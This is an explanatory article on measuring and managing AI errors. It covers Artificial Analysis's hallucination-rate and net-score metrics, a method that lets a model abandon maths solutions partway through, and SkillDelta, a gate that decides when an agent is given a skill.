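The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in its test of factual knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the test began in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, lists a top score of 54.

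The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*, which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

| Model | Effort setting | Month of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |
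| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

The two Gemini figures also appear on the AA-Omniscience page. The Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 figure from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

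A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, for a rate of 100%. A second model gets 10 right and 18 wrong and declines 72, for a rate of 20%, although it makes nearly twice as many false statements. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't distinguish guesses from wrong answers that the available evidence supported.

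The net score and the hallucination rate together determine how many questions a model got right and wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude would rank above Gemini if the penalty for each wrong answer were below about 0.5 points, which corresponds to a required confidence of about a third. Which model is better therefore depends on how much an error harms the user.

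Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had lowered the rate from 92% to 51% at maximum effort while getting slightly more questions right. That test used the older set of questions, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean the newer model guesses more.

### Stopping partway through a solution

A language model that works through a maths problem step by step may write thousands of words before reaching a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues let the model stop early without answering. They had each model write complete solutions, marked the final answers right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state, at every point in the text, whether the final answer would be right. In use, the network updates its estimate after each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and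 the model stops when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold.

The threshold represents the value of the alternative, such as passing the problem to a stronger model. Ignoring computing costs, if the stronger model would solve 40% of the abandoned problems, the first model should stop when its own chance of success falls below 40%.

Davidov and colleagues tested this method on two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, and compared it with methods that decide whether to abstain before the model starts writing or at one fixed point. The table gives the accuracy on competition problems when the model abstains on 90% of them.

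| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best method with one fixed decision point | Checking at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On school-level problems, where both models already answered nearly 90% correctly, checking at every token raised accuracy to 92% at 10% abstention and 99% at 90% abstention. Deciding whether to abstain before the model writes anything saves the most computing. Checking at every token kept 63–86% of that saving at 10% abstention and 92–95% at 90% abstention.

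These accuracies leave out the problems that the model could have solved but abandoned. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 gets 16 right without abstention. With 90% abstention, it answers ten and gets about six right. It gives up about ten right answers on the 90 abandoned problems, so passing those problems to an alternative raises the total number solved only if the alternative solves more than about 11% of them.

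The rule can also stop too early. Suppose the alternative is worth 0.5 and the model's chance of success is 45%, but the next few lines will show whether that chance is really 90% or zero. The rule stops at once and gets 0.5. A model that wrote those lines first would finish the good solutions, abandon the bad ones, and average 0.7. Davidov and colleagues include this value of waiting in their theorem. They prove that the rule beats a decision at one fixed point if solutions that look bad never recover before that point.

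Checking at every token also gives random error hundreds of chances to push the estimate below the threshold, so the abandoned solutions are likely to be better on average than estimated. Setting the threshold on held-out data partly avoids this difficulty, because the operator then doesn't need accurate probabilities to control what share of problems is abandoned. In the tests, that share differed from its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. An operator who sets the threshold equal to the value of the alternative needs accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy could be improved.

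### Deciding when an agent should use a skill

An AI agent can receive a *skill*, a written procedure for a type of task, such as a medical calculation. Skills use up tokens and sometimes make the agent do worse. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillDelta, a gate that supplies a skill only if its predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

The gate predicts how much a skill will change the agent's success, because a high success rate with a skill doesn't show that the skill helped. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of two tasks with a skill. If it succeeds 80% of the time on the first task and 40% on the second without the skill, the skill helps only on the second. Xu and colleagues ran the agent on past tasks with and without the skill and recorded the change in success. For a new task, the gate averages the changes on up to six similar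 past tasks, giving more weight to the most similar ones. The main tests used a threshold of zero.

Xu and colleagues tested three agents on five sets of tasks, which makes 15 combinations. The averages were:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never use the skill | 50.7% |
| Use the skill when the predicted gain is positive | 63.1% |
| Always use the skill | 64.0% |

The gate used 20.8% fewer tokens than always supplying the skill, but it completed fewer tasks in 12 of the 15 combinations. The results varied widely. On medical calculations, one agent's success rate rose from 83.3% to 88.3% with 41% fewer tokens. On a set of programming tasks, another agent's success rate fell from 51.4% to 47.4% with 49% fewer tokens.

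The skills raised success by an average of 13 percentage points, so the earlier margin formula suggests a negative margin. A threshold of zero was therefore too strict for anyone who cared only about success. The predictions were noisy, since most of the tests for two of the agents ran each past task only once with the skill and once without. If a skill makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time, one such pair will appear to show a benefit 25% of the time and harm 25%. The gate also withheld the skill if none of the similar tasks had shown any change, even though the skill usually helped. The cost of tokens, however, is a reason for a higher threshold.

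The gate completed 4.3 percentage points more tasks than a random policy that used skills as often as the gate did, and it was ahead in all 15 combinations. About 3.7 of those points came from using skills more in the groups of tasks where they helped most, and only 0.6 from choosing between tasks within a group. In one combination, the choices within groups were worse than random. A simple rule for each group of tasks might therefore capture most of the benefit.

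Asking the agents to decide for themselves worked poorly as a filter. They chose to use the skill on more than 91% of tasks in 14 of the 15 combinations. Counting the tokens spent on asking, they used between 2.6% and 98.2% more tokens than if they had always received the skill. SkillDelta's savings don't account for running the past tasks twice, so the gate produces a net saving only if the agent will face many similar tasks before the agent or the skill changes.
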